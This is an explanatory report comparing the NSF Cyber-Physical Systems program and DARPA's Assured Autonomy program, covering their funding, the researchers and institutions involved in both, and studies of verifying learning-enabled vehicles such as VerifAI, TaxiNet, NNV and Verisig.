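# The NSF Cyber-Physical Systems program and DARPA Assured Autonomy: people, money and influence

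## What were the two programs, and were they formally connected?

The National Science Foundation's Cyber-Physical Systems program (NSF CPS) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's (DARPA) Assured Autonomy program have both funded research on software-controlled machines. NSF funds basic research across the sciences, while DARPA is the Pentagon's agency for ambitious, high-risk technology. NSF CPS held its first competition in 2009 and covers systems ranging from power grids to medical devices. Assured Autonomy ran from 2018 to about 2022, and its single aim was to make safety guarantees possible for vehicles and other machines whose software learns from data.

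NSF and DARPA ran the two programs separately. DARPA was not a partner in NSF's 2008, 2015 or 2019 CPS calls for proposals. The agencies' main formal contact was through a government-wide committee on computing research.

### Why learning defeats the usual safety argument

A cyber-physical system (CPS) uses software to sense and control physical processes. The NSF program's 2019 call for proposals, *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, gives examples ranging from airplanes and the smart grid down to medical devices and micro-scale robots.

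Engineers argue for the safety of such a system with an assurance case, a structured argument that links safety claims to the evidence for them. The evidence traditionally comes from tests and other engineering data. Mathematical models strengthen this evidence because engineers can use them to run simulations or prove properties of the system before they build anything.

In *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for potential bidders, Neema (2017) compared two kinds of brake-by-wire system to show the limits of safety assurance. Sandeep Neema was the DARPA program manager who launched Assured Autonomy. In the manual kind of system, the driver presses a pedal and electronics carry the command to the brakes. Engineers can assure its safety because they can specify what should happen at every pedal position, model it and test it. In the automated kind, the car brakes by itself to avoid a collision.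 A trained neural network interprets data from a vision sensor, and an adaptive controller learns how the car responds. According to Neema, nobody could assure the safety of the automated kind.

Test results are less reliable in the automated case for two reasons. First, the network learns what counts as an obstacle from training examples instead of following a written rule, so good results on one set of images are weak evidence of how it will handle a different kind. Second, the controller may keep changing after testing ends, and the results would then no longer describe the system on the road. When DARPA (2017) announced the program, Neema said that existing methods assume that systems do not learn and evolve once deployed.

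One alternative to making the argument is to drive until the accident statistics look good enough. Neema's briefing cited a 2016 RAND report that this would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation reduces the number of physical trials, but DARPA had little confidence in it for rare events with severe consequences, which matter most for safety.

### The NSF program

NSF opened its program with *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (2008), a call for proposals due in February 2009. It expected to spend about $30 million on up to 40 awards. Its computing and engineering directorates led the program together, partly because computer science builds on discrete mathematics and engineering mostly on continuous mathematics. NSF thought it impossible to guarantee safety by design without a theory that joined the two. NSF also wanted to create a research community, so it offered up to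 $200,000 a year for a Cyber-Physical Systems Virtual Organization (CPS-VO), which became the community's website and tool platform.

By 2019 the program had three sizes of grant. Small grants were limited to $500,000 and medium grants to $1.2 million, both over at most three years. Frontier grants could be as large as $7 million over four to five years, but only for a challenge that a set of smaller projects could not meet. NSF expected to make 35 to 45 awards that year from $51.5 million. In NSF's *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (2015), the two smaller classes were "Breakthrough" and "Synergy", and the budget was $34 million. NSF later raised the limit for small projects to $600,000, according to its program page, *CyberPhysical Systems (CPS)*.

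NSF chooses among proposals by merit review, its form of peer review, using criteria approved by its governing board. Applicants pick the system and the problem, and NSF asks mainly that the results carry over to other kinds of system. In its 2019 call, for example, NSF asked what verification could mean for autonomous systems that learn from experience and left the answer to applicants.

### The DARPA program

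DARPA's Assured Autonomy program took up much the same question, but on a schedule. The program's web page, *Assured Autonomy*, defines a learning-enabled component (LEC) as one whose behavior depends on knowledge that it acquires and updates through a learning process, in a changing and unstructured environment. A learning-enabled cyber-physical system (LE-CPS) contains at least one LEC. DARPA deliberately made the LEC definition broad enough to cover image classifiers, controllers that learn by trial and error, and algorithms that learn how a machine moves.

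The goal was continual assurance. Engineers would provisionally assure a system's safety and correct function at design time, then monitor, update and re-evaluate that assurance while the system ran. Conditional evidence, which holds only while certain conditions do, makes this workable. Suppose a team proves that a ship will keep clear of other vessels as long as its camera images resemble its training data. The weather may change the images, so the proof alone does not make the ship safe. But an onboard monitor can check whether the images still resemble the training data, and the assurance case can become stronger or weaker accordingly.

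Neema divided the work into four technical areas:

- Design for assurance covered tools to design and verify systems with LECs, including formal proofs and simulations that provoke unexpected behavior.
- Assurance monitoring and control covered learning methods that respect safety limits, and monitors that enforce those limits or detect when operating conditions drift away from the training data.
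- Dynamic assurance covered assurance cases in a formal language that a computer can re-evaluate during operation.
- Integration and experimentation covered the test platforms, with their simulators and challenge problems.

DARPA expected to pay for two platforms, to show that the methods did not depend on one type of vehicle. The briefing's example was an autonomous surface ship. It would first learn to recognize objects and follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, then learn the tactics of a vessel trying to evade it, and finally trail that vessel. The first two stages would take place in simulation and the last on a physical stand-in for the ship.

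The plan had a first phase of 18 months and two more of 15 months each, from May 2018 to April 2022. Each was to end in a demonstration. Neema attached these targets:

| Measure | Starting point | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System dimensions a design tool can handle | 10+ | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Number of LECs (complexity) | None | 1–2 (low) | 2–4 (mid) | 4–6 (high) |
| Monitoring overhead | None given | 50% | 30% | 10% |
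| Pieces of conditional evidence in the assurance case | None given | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | One tenth | One hundredth | One thousandth |

A system's dimensions are, roughly, the variables needed to describe its state, such as position, speed and heading. Overhead is the extra load that monitoring puts on the system's resources. The last row implies that the number of physical trials would fall to somewhere between 10 and 100. But Neema labeled the numbers as illustrations and told bidders to propose their own measures, so the numbers are better evidence of DARPA's ambition than of what any team had promised.

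### Grants and contracts

A researcher with money from both programs had two quite different sets of obligations.

Applicants for NSF CPS grants defined their own problems, whereas DARPA set the goal for Assured Autonomy. The platform teams then wrote the challenge problems on which all the other teams had to demonstrate their tools. Bidders still had some freedom, since each proposal had to include a sample problem and its own milestones for every phase.

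The programs differed more in what they required researchers to deliver. NSF required plans for doing the research, testing the ideas and spreading the results beyond academic publications. DARPA's research contractors, which the agency calls performers, had to deliver working parts that fit with other people's work. Design teams had to supply tools with documented interfaces, and evidence that the assurance-case teams could use. Monitoring teams had to supply software that ran on the platforms. DARPA also expected the contractors to have an agreement to cooperate.

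Reviewers judged proposals before NSF awarded any money, and applicants set the measures of success for the work that followed. DARPA scheduled public tests of progress at the end of each phase and had the platform teams check the other teams' assurance by experiment. An organization that won a platform award could not also work in the other three areas, which kept the testers separate from the teams they tested.

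The legal instrument matters less than this division of labor. In August 2017, the same office offered only procurement contracts for another program, DARPA's *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017). DARPA (2023) also allowed grants and cooperative agreements in a general call.

### Formal links between the agencies

DARPA was not a partner in NSF CPS in 2015 or 2019. The partners in 2015 were the Departments of Homeland Security and Transportation, NASA and the National Institutes of Health. They described their own research needs in the call for proposals and supplied contact officers, and the two departments could also transfer money to NSF for projects they wanted to support. By 2019 NASA had left, and the Department of Agriculture and the German Research Foundation had joined.

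Readers could mistake two details in the 2015 call for signs of a connection between the programs. Homeland Security took part through its Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency, which is separate from DARPA despite the similar name. NASA described an interest in "Assured Autonomy for Aviation Transformation" two years before DARPA's announcement, so the phrase "assured autonomy" was already in use among NSF's partners.

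NSF's original call and later program page also do not mention DARPA, and neither DARPA's announcement nor Neema's briefing mentions NSF. A joint solicitation therefore looks unlikely, though it is still possible because these documents do not cover every year's call.

Both agencies sat on the federal subcommittee for Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD), which coordinates computing research across the government. NITRD (2018) listed a representative from each, and NSF's was also co-chair. But much of the detailed coordination happens in working groups. DARPA belonged to those on cybersecurity, privacy and social computing. It was not listed in the cyber-physical systems group or the High Confidence Software and Systems group, whose priorities that year included "assured autonomous and artificial intelligence technologies". NSF was in both, as were the Air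 Force, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

The closest documented overlap was in the cybersecurity group, where NITRD listed both agencies under work on resilient cyber-physical systems and on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving that software behaves correctly. The listing shows that the agencies shared an interest in this work, but not that they ran a joint project.

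NSF and DARPA had once been closer on this subject. Both supported the 2003 launch of ESCHER, a consortium for embedded software, according to NITRD, and NITRD's *High Confidence Software and Systems (HCSS)* (2005) lists both as members of its high-confidence group. The equivalent document for the fiscal 2009 budget, also titled *High Confidence Software and Systems (HCSS)*, lists NSF but not DARPA. So DARPA had been absent from the group for nearly a decade when Assured Autonomy began.

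The two programs may have had a later link through one person. In fiscal 2020 NITRD merged its cyber-physical and high-confidence groups, and the merged group's page features William Bradley Martin of the NSA. In May 2022, *Assured Autonomy* (2022), from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), listed William Martin as the DARPA program's project lead. They may well be the same man, but neither source confirms it.

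Budget tables do little to show how much the agencies' work overlapped. NITRD (2019) put NSF's fiscal 2018 spending on networked physical systems at $75 million and DARPA's at zero. DARPA's figure stays at zero through fiscal 2021, even though Assured Autonomy was cyber-physical research by DARPA's own definition. DARPA does not publish its AI spending in these tables, and that spending may include the program's money.

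DARPA (2017) invited potential bidders to Neema's briefing, and the CPS-VO website, which NSF had set up, carried the notice to NSF's research community. Reposting a public notice takes no agreement between agencies, but these researchers were the most likely to respond to the invitation.

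## Which people and institutions worked in both programs?

Public records show that four people worked in both programs: Sanjit Seshia and Claire Tomlin of the University of California, Berkeley, Insup Lee of the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), and Ivan Ruchkin, who moved from Penn to the University of Florida. Seshia and Tomlin had funding from both programs at the same time. Ruchkin won his NSF awards only after Assured Autonomy had ended.

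A person counts as having worked in both programs only if they have an NSF CPS award on record and a documented role in Assured Autonomy, such as authorship of a paper that credits the program. A shared employer is not enough, because separate laboratories at the same university can hold NSF grants and DARPA contracts without ever working together. Other NSF grants are not enough either, because NSF also funds research on safe autonomous systems outside its CPS program.

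### The shared investigators

The evidence is strongest for the two Berkeley researchers. Seshia led VeHICaL, a Frontier project on vehicles that share control with a person, and Tomlin was a co-investigator. CPS-VO's *VeHICaL* (2018) dates the award from September 2016 to August 2021. A later slide by Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues, also titled *VeHICaL*, gives the end date as August 2023, so NSF probably extended the award. With either end date, the award overlapped with most of Assured Autonomy.

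Both researchers also published work that credits the two programs side by side. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, presented a toolkit for finding failures in simulation. Seshia is the last author, and a note on the first page credits both VeHICaL and Assured Autonomy. Tomlin is an author of a paper on safe robot navigation by Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2019), *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments*, which credits the same pair. (Its first author is Andrea Bajcsy. Ruzena Bajcsy, a VeHICaL co-investigator, is a different person.)

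Such acknowledgments are good evidence that a researcher drew on both programs, but they do not show which program paid for which work. The VerifAI acknowledgment also lists three more NSF awards, another DARPA program, two research centers and a donated graphics processor.

An undated CPS-VO list of NSF CPS investigators includes Lee for a project on detecting and recovering from sensor attacks. He is also the last author of *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021), which tested a monitoring method on an underwater-vehicle problem from Assured Autonomy. The paper credits DARPA contract FA8750-18-C-0090 without naming the program. The contract almost certainly belonged to Assured Autonomy, because its number comes directly after that of Vanderbilt University's Assured Autonomy contract, and DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly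 Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) names Penn among the program's teams.

Ruchkin, the paper's first author, now leads the NSF project that CPS-VO's *Rigorous Assumption Engineering for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes.

| Person | Institution | NSF award and dates | Assured Autonomy role | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanjit Seshia | Berkeley | 1545126, lead investigator; September 2016 to August 2021 or 2023 | Co-author of the VerifAI toolkit | CPS-VO; Seshia and colleagues; Dreossi and colleagues |
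| Claire Tomlin | Berkeley | 1545126, co-investigator; same dates | Co-author of safe-navigation research under agreement FA8750-18-C-0101 | CPS-VO; Bajcsy and colleagues |
| Insup Lee | Penn | 2143274 and 2143256; no dates listed | Co-author of monitoring research under contract FA8750-18-C-0090 | CPS-VO; Ruchkin and colleagues |
| Ivan Ruchkin | Penn, then Florida | 2440920; June 2025 to May 2030 | First author of the same monitoring research | CPS-VO; Ruchkin and colleagues |

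### Researchers with evidence on one side only

Nobody from Vanderbilt is in the table, although the university was one of Assured Autonomy's main performers. Janos Sztipanovits comes closest to qualifying. Vardhan, a researcher on his team, describes working with him on Assured Autonomy in 2019 and 2020, testing for rare failures and detecting inputs unlike the training data. Sztipanovits's Vanderbilt University profile, *Janos Sztipanovits*, lists two CPS-VO projects. NSF established CPS-VO, but the profile doesn't include award numbers or his role in the projects.

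*Tools for Assured Autonomy*, a student presentation by Sigdel, names Gabor Karsai as principal investigator for Vanderbilt's toolchain in the Assured Autonomy program, but no NSF CPS award in his name has been found.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), from Taylor Johnson's group at Vanderbilt, credits Assured Autonomy and three NSF grants. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) labels one of those grants "FMitF", short for Formal Methods in the Field, a separate NSF program. The other two may or may not be CPS awards, so these papers don't establish whether Johnson worked in both programs.

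Xenofon Koutsoukos, also of Vanderbilt, won an NSF CAREER award, a grant for early-career researchers, in 2004, according to DARPA's *Xenofon Koutsoukos*. That was five years before NSF CPS held its first competition.

At Penn, George Pappas and Rajeev Alur worked with Lee on verifying neural-network controllers, and Ruchkin and colleagues built on that research. Neither Pappas nor Alur has a confirmed award or program role of his own. CPS-VO's *Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* describes James Weimer's NSF CAREER award. Ruchkin and colleagues thank Weimer for helping to develop the underwater-vehicle simulator, so he probably had a role in Assured Autonomy, but this does not show that he worked under the contract.

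CPS-VO documents a CAREER award (number 2002405) on AI-controlled cyber-physical systems to Yasser Shoukry of the University of California, Irvine, but he has no confirmed role in the DARPA program.

The count of four is therefore a minimum. The CPS-VO list of investigators omits Shoukry, who had an award, so other people missing from the list may have had one too. A full search of NSF's award records could well add people from Vanderbilt and Penn.

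### Performers outside the pattern

By January 2020 the program had three test platforms instead of the planned two, in the air, on land and under water, and none of them came from the university groups. Companies and the Army supplied the vehicles and the problems, and other companies built assurance tools alongside the academics:

- **Boeing** provided an aircraft simulation and a small test aircraft. Its problems concerned taxiing on an airfield.
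- **Northrop Grumman** worked with Vanderbilt and Penn on an autonomous undersea vehicle that inspects structures on the seafloor. It also helped to develop the simulator that Ruchkin and colleagues used.
- **The Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center** worked with HRL Laboratories on the Polaris MRZR, a military off-road vehicle.
- **HRL Laboratories** built a toolkit called ExACT. According to HRL Laboratories' *The ExACT Tools for Safe Autonomy*, it uses mathematics to verify that a vehicle's guidance algorithms are correct and safe. DARPA adds that HRL combined computer-checked proofs with a monitor that measures how far the real vehicle departs from its mathematical model.
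- **Collins Aerospace** worked with Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal credits the team with methods for specifying what each component must guarantee, and for building assurance cases that a computer can check.
- **SGT Inc.** was on the aircraft problem with Berkeley and Collins. DARPA does not separate its contribution from theirs.
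- **Imperial College London** joined through its SAIL research group, which announced its award in March 2018 but described only the program's general goal.

The clearest difference was that these organizations had vehicles and the NSF-funded groups did not. A university team could develop a collision-avoidance method and test it on a small robot, as Bajcsy and colleagues did with a TurtleBot. But it could not easily supply a test aircraft or judge which taxiing problems mattered to the military.

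Collins also brought knowledge of aviation certification. Its team explained that civil certification assumes engineers can completely specify and verify a component's behavior before it flies. Learning-enabled components violate that assumption, so a better algorithm alone would not be enough to get them approved.

The difference is smaller for verification tools, where industry and universities did similar work. For example, HRL and Collins developed monitors, as did Penn. The program's Assured Autonomy Tools Portal lists more than 20 tools, but most entries name no owner, so it doesn't show how the work was divided.

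### Movement between DARPA, NSF and universities

Sandeep Neema, who launched Assured Autonomy, spent most of his earlier career at Vanderbilt. He earned his doctorate at its Institute for Software Integrated Systems between 1997 and 2000, according to Vanderbilt University's *Sandeep Neema*. Before joining DARPA in July 2016, he was a research associate professor at Vanderbilt and a senior research scientist at the institute, according to his DARPA staff page from that year, *Dr. Sandeep Neema*. He had also worked on several DARPA programs as a researcher.

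A later biography, also titled *Dr. Sandeep Neema*, says that he managed DARPA programs until September 2022 and has been a professor at Vanderbilt since August 2020, so he held both posts for about two years. Vanderbilt was a performer in Assured Autonomy, which he had conceived, both before his appointment and during those two years. By May 2022, however, the Pentagon's operational test office listed William Martin as the program's project lead.

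Neema's two posts were public. *Should You Rely on That AI?* (2021), the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security's slides for a January 2021 panel, lists both titles under his name. DARPA's biographies contain no evidence of impropriety, but they do not show which conflict-of-interest rules applied, whether he stepped aside from decisions about Vanderbilt, or who chose the performers.

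Neema also conceived DARPA's program on Assured Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), which combines neural networks with rule-based reasoning. DARPA (2023) named Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Collins among ANSR's performers, so at least three organizations from Assured Autonomy continued into the new program. Neema had left DARPA by then, and he now directs the Vanderbilt institute where he trained, according to Vanderbilt University.

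Sztipanovits, the institute's founding director, had made a similar move almost two decades earlier. He was a program manager and acting deputy director of DARPA's Information Technology Office between 1999 and 2002. The Science of Security Virtual Organization credits him with establishing two research programs there, one on networked embedded systems and one on the model-based design of embedded software. Neema's 2016 staff page lists what appears to be the second program among those he had worked on as a researcher. Koutsoukos joined DARPA in June 2025 to develop programs in cyber-physical systems, with an emphasis on systems that learn.

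These three careers connect DARPA with Vanderbilt, while Helen Gill's connects it with NSF. Gill directed NSF programs in software engineering and programming languages before she went to DARPA, where she developed research on embedded software and hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches between modes. She then returned to NSF to run its Embedded and Hybrid Systems program. In August 2010, she gave a presentation at the first national meeting of NSF CPS investigators (Gill 2010, *Opening of the 1st National CPS PI Meeting*).

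Gill, who had managed DARPA research on closely related problems, helped to run NSF's work in the field from early on. Gill's move came well before Assured Autonomy, so it does not link the two programs.

### Ivan Ruchkin's path from DARPA to NSF

Ruchkin's career shows how a research question could pass from one program to the other. At Penn he worked on conditional evidence, particularly how engineers can tell during operation whether the assumptions behind a safety proof still hold.

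Ruchkin and colleagues verified a system under explicit assumptions, built a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that it held, and combined the estimates into a single level of confidence in the proof. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, so estimates of 0.9 and 0.8 give a combined confidence of 0.72.

The researchers tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 meters from it. The two assumptions were that the vehicle's position and heading lay within the region the proof covered and that the vehicle behaved as its mathematical model predicted. They ran 194 simulations, each with a 33% chance that a fin would stick and limit how sharply the vehicle could turn.

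When the assumptions failed, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time, so the assumptions were worth monitoring. The researchers scored the monitors on how well they separated safe from unsafe runs, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Multiplying the two monitors' estimates scored 0.82, slightly above the better monitor alone at 0.80, while the other scored 0.66. A statistical method that learned from joint data on the monitors and assumptions scored 0.92. The tests were all in simulation and covered only two assumptions, and the researchers say that extending their mathematical guarantees to three or more monitors would be hard.

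The paper also called for verification techniques that build detailed assumptions from the bottom up, because breaking down large ones is difficult. Ruchkin's later NSF CAREER project starts with much the same problem. It aims to discover and represent the assumptions behind a learning-enabled system, then check them before and during operation, and help the system recover when one fails. Its test cases again include underwater vehicles, along with small racing cars and modeled street traffic. The University of Florida's *Ruchkin Receives NSF CAREER Award* (2025) puts the award at $600,000 over five years.

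Ruchkin had already received an NSF award as a professor. The University of Florida's *Ruchkin Works to Make Cyber-Physical Systems Safer and More Predictable* (2024) announced funding for a project on what happens when a neural network passes its output to conventional control software. CPS-VO's *Neuro-Symbolic Bridge* lists the project as a small CPS grant and describes the problem as a mismatch between the network's uncertainty and what the downstream software assumes.

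Records show that Ruchkin worked under the DARPA contract and later received NSF awards. The closely matching subject matter suggests but does not prove that the DARPA work led to the awards. The CAREER abstract does not mention DARPA, and the Army and Navy research offices also supported the Penn paper, so the idea cannot be credited to Assured Autonomy alone.

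## What did each program pay for in the same line of research?

In the two best-documented cases, the funding overlaps too much to credit one program with the ideas and the other with applying them. At Berkeley, an NSF CPS project and Assured Autonomy both supported the VerifAI toolkit, and each program presented it as its own result. At Vanderbilt and Penn, DARPA contracts paid for new mathematics as well as engineering tools. Some of the resulting papers also acknowledge NSF grants, but none of those grants is known to be a CPS award.

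### Berkeley: VeHICaL and VerifAI

VeHICaL started almost a year before DARPA announced Assured Autonomy. According to CPS-VO (2018), the researchers wanted to design a vehicle's controller and its human interface together and prove that the combination was safe.

The project's publications also include early work on falsification, the automated search for a simulated situation in which a system violates its specification. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia published *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* in 2017, before Assured Autonomy's research began.

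VeHICaL's researchers also count Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes, among the project's results. A Scenic program gives ranges and probabilities from which a computer can generate many different scenes. One program might place a stopped car within half a meter of the middle of its lane and another car 5 to 8 meters behind it. Scenic first appeared in a technical report in 2018, the year Assured Autonomy began, so the date doesn't show whether DARPA money helped fund it.

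VerifAI combines Scenic with falsification. It gets around a basic difficulty with neural networks that interpret images, which is that nobody can write down in terms of pixels what counts as a traffic cone. But an engineer can easily say how far a car must stay from one. VerifAI therefore checks the behavior of the whole vehicle, as Dreossi and colleagues explain:

1. The engineer writes a Scenic program for the surroundings and a rule for the vehicle, such as a minimum distance from the cones.
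2. A sampler picks a scene. Some samplers choose at random or spread their choices evenly, while "active" samplers use the results of earlier runs to move toward scenes that are likely to cause failures.
3. A simulator runs the vehicle's control software in that scene.
4. A monitor scores the run. A positive score means that the vehicle obeyed the rule and a negative score means that it broke it. The size of the score shows by how much.
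5. VerifAI records each failure in an error table, with a column for every feature of the scene. Engineers can then look for features that the failures share, or use the failures to make new training images.

In one test, a simulated self-driving car had to steer around a broken-down car and some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the self-driving car was supposed to start changing lanes at 15 meters. VerifAI varied the positions of the objects, the color of the broken-down car, and the self-driving car's speed and reaction time. When the broken-down car behind the cones was orange, the network missed the cones, so the self-driving car changed lanes too late and crashed.

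The 2019 VerifAI paper credits four NSF grants, of which only VeHICaL is confirmed as a CPS award. The paper's DARPA funding came from Assured Autonomy and from BRASS, a program on adaptable software.

In November 2019, Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues presented Scenic and VerifAI as results of VeHICaL in *CPS*, a set of slides for an NSF meeting. The slides used the traffic-cone scenario as a case study and listed aircraft among VerifAI's applications. Two months later, DARPA published an article presenting VerifAI as a product of Assured Autonomy. The text of the slides doesn't mention DARPA, and DARPA's article doesn't mention NSF. Both programs had a fair claim, since the paper credits them both, but anyone who listed their achievements from their own publicity would count VerifAI twice.

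### Boeing's taxiing system

DARPA's most distinctive contribution to this line of work was a problem from industry. For Assured Autonomy, Boeing developed TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline and its angle to it. A conventional controller then steers the aircraft. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline.

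In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used VerifAI to test TaxiNet in a flight simulator. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they couldn't aim their tests at known gaps. They varied the aircraft's starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 meters from the centerline, the researchers relaxed Boeing's rule to require that it come within 1.5 meters of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run.

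TaxiNet met the relaxed rule in only 55% of more than 4,000 runs, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway entirely. It did badly in the dim light of early morning and at an intersection where another runway hid the markings. It was erratic on clear afternoons, and the researchers suspected that the aircraft's own shadow was disrupting the network's estimates. The erratic behavior disappeared when they turned off shadows in the simulator. They also reran the failed runs with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimate. The aircraft then always met the rule, so the network was at fault, not the controller.

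The researchers retrained the network in several ways, using the same number of images as Boeing had:

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the relaxed rule | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images from problem areas | 86% | 0.5% |

The new training images covered the same runway and range of conditions as the tests, so these large improvements don't show how the network would do at another airport. Even the best version usually strayed several meters from the centerline at the intersection, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a prototype never meant for real use.

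The study credits the same four NSF grants and two DARPA programs as the VerifAI paper. While working on a DARPA problem, the researchers extended Scenic, a language NSF had helped pay for, so that an active sampler could choose some of the values in a scene. They released the extension publicly.

### Vanderbilt and Penn: proving that a controller is safe

VerifAI can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. Reachability analysis can prove this, at least for a mathematical model of the system, because it computes a set containing every state the system can reach. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool from Vanderbilt that performs this analysis for systems controlled by neural networks.

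NNV starts with a range of possible conditions, such as all speeds between 29 and 30 meters per second. It passes the range through the network one layer at a time to find every command the network might give. It then applies those commands to a model of the vehicle to find every state the vehicle could be in a moment later, and repeats the process. If none of these states is unsafe, the vehicle is safe for the period the analysis covers, provided that the model is right.

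Exact calculation is slow because the sets keep splitting into more pieces, so NNV can also compute a larger set that is easier to handle. The larger set may include unsafe states that the vehicle could never reach. When that set contains an unsafe state, NNV runs random simulations to look for a real failure, and reports "unknown" if it doesn't find one.

Tran and colleagues applied NNV to a cruise-control network with five layers of 20 neurons. The controlled car was traveling at about 30 m/s, roughly 60 meters behind another car, when the other car braked hard. For the next five seconds, the gap had to stay at least 10 meters plus the distance the controlled car would cover in 1.4 seconds, or 52 meters at 30 m/s.

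With a simple linear model of the two cars, the system was safe when the lead car started at 27 to 30 m/s and unsafe at 24 to 27 m/s. Once the researchers added friction to the model, the system was unsafe at every speed they tried, even though at 30 m/s friction contributed only 0.09 to an equation in which the braking command contributed 10.

Tran and colleagues attributed the failures to the network's training, which had used the model without friction. But they also switched from a model that moves in steps of a tenth of a second to one that moves continuously, so friction may not fully explain the failures. The proof of safety no longer held after a small change in the model. Ruchkin's monitors at Penn address the same weakness by estimating whether a vehicle still behaves as its model predicts.

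Penn's own method for proving safety, presented by Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues in *Verisig* (2018), applies to networks whose neurons use the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The method replaces each neuron with a quantity g that starts at ½ and changes over time according to dg/dt = x·g(1 − g), where x is the neuron's input. After one unit of time, g equals σ(x), the neuron's output. This turns the network into a hybrid system, in which each layer has its own mode and each switch between modes applies the next layer's weights. Engineers often model vehicles as hybrid systems too, so the researchers could combine the two models and analyze them with existing reachability tools. They used the method to verify that a simulated quadrotor would reach its goal without hitting obstacles.

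Verisig credits Penn's DARPA contract, the Office of Naval Research and NSF grant CNS-1837244. "CNS" stands for an NSF division, so the number alone does not show whether the grant came from the CPS program.

The University of Pennsylvania lists Insup Lee as principal investigator of its Assured Autonomy team and Rajeev Alur, George Pappas and James Weimer among the members. All four co-wrote Verisig. If Weimer's NSF CAREER award came from the CPS program, he is a fifth person who worked in both programs.

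### The ALC toolchain and the Phase 1 demonstrations

NNV was part of a larger Vanderbilt project for DARPA called ALC. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* lists Taylor Johnson, Xenofon Koutsoukos, Janos Sztipanovits and Abhishek Dubey as co-investigators under Gabor Karsai. The project had three parts:

- Verification tools analyzed trained networks before use.
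- "Assurance monitors" checked whether a new input resembled the training data and calculated how far engineers could trust the network's output.
- A toolchain brought these methods together, so that engineers could model a vehicle, train and test its networks and build the assurance case in one place.

In Phase 1, Vanderbilt and Penn tested their technology on the undersea vehicle, which had to do its inspection without a prior map of the area. DARPA says the vehicle completed the mission from basic guidance instead of detailed instructions, and combined what would normally be several missions into one. DARPA also says this saved significant time and energy, but doesn't say how much.

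The air demonstration included a live test in which a small aircraft's software detected an obstacle during taxiing and steered around it. When the camera image became noisy or obscured, the software stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely. These tests involved safety methods that run during operation, so they don't show how the retrained versions of TaxiNet would have performed on a real runway.

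On land, HRL Laboratories first used its tools to look for situations in which a learning system might behave unexpectedly, then confirmed in simulation that those situations led to unsafe behavior. It then put its software on the Army's Polaris MRZR. The vehicle had to follow a planned path and avoid obstacles, using a component that separated the ground from other objects in laser-scanner data. DARPA reports "significant performance improvements over a baseline system" but again gives no figures.

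### Did NSF pay for ideas and DARPA for integration?

Some evidence supports this account. NSF funded falsification research at Berkeley before Assured Autonomy existed, while DARPA brought in Boeing, Northrop Grumman and the Army. ALC was largely an integration project, and NSF had no equivalent to DARPA's Phase 1 demonstrations.

But DARPA also paid for basic research. Verisig introduced a new mathematical method in the program's first year. Ruchkin and colleagues' paper on monitoring the assumptions behind safety proofs is a stronger example. Much of it consists of theorems, and it credits DARPA, the Army and the Navy but not NSF.

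The main theorem shows that a monitor's stated confidence differs from the true chance that the system is safe by at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃ on average. The term e₁ accounts for runs that turn out safe even though the model could not have produced them, e₂ accounts for runs that turn out safe even though the assumptions failed, and e₃ is the monitor's error in assessing the assumptions. For example, if these values are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, the confidence is off by at most 0.10 on average.

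NSF supported practical work as well as theory. VeHICaL's 2019 slides list open-source tools and datasets, and work with AAA and LG on testing self-driving cars at a dedicated facility. Both NSF and DARPA paid for ideas and tools. The clearest difference is that DARPA also provided vehicles and problems from industry and the military.

| Work | NSF funding credited | DARPA funding credited | Other funders credited |
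|---|---|---|---|
| VerifAI (Dreossi and colleagues) | VeHICaL and three other grants | Assured Autonomy and BRASS | iCyPhy, Berkeley Deep Drive, NVIDIA |
| Taxiing study (Fremont and colleagues) | The same four grants | Assured Autonomy and BRASS | Toyota through iCyPhy, Berkeley Deep Drive |
| Verisig (Ivanov and colleagues) | One grant, program not named | Contract FA8750-18-C-0090 | Office of Naval Research |
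| NNV (Tran and colleagues) | Two grants from other NSF programs | Contract FA8750-18-C-0089 | Air Force Office of Scientific Research |
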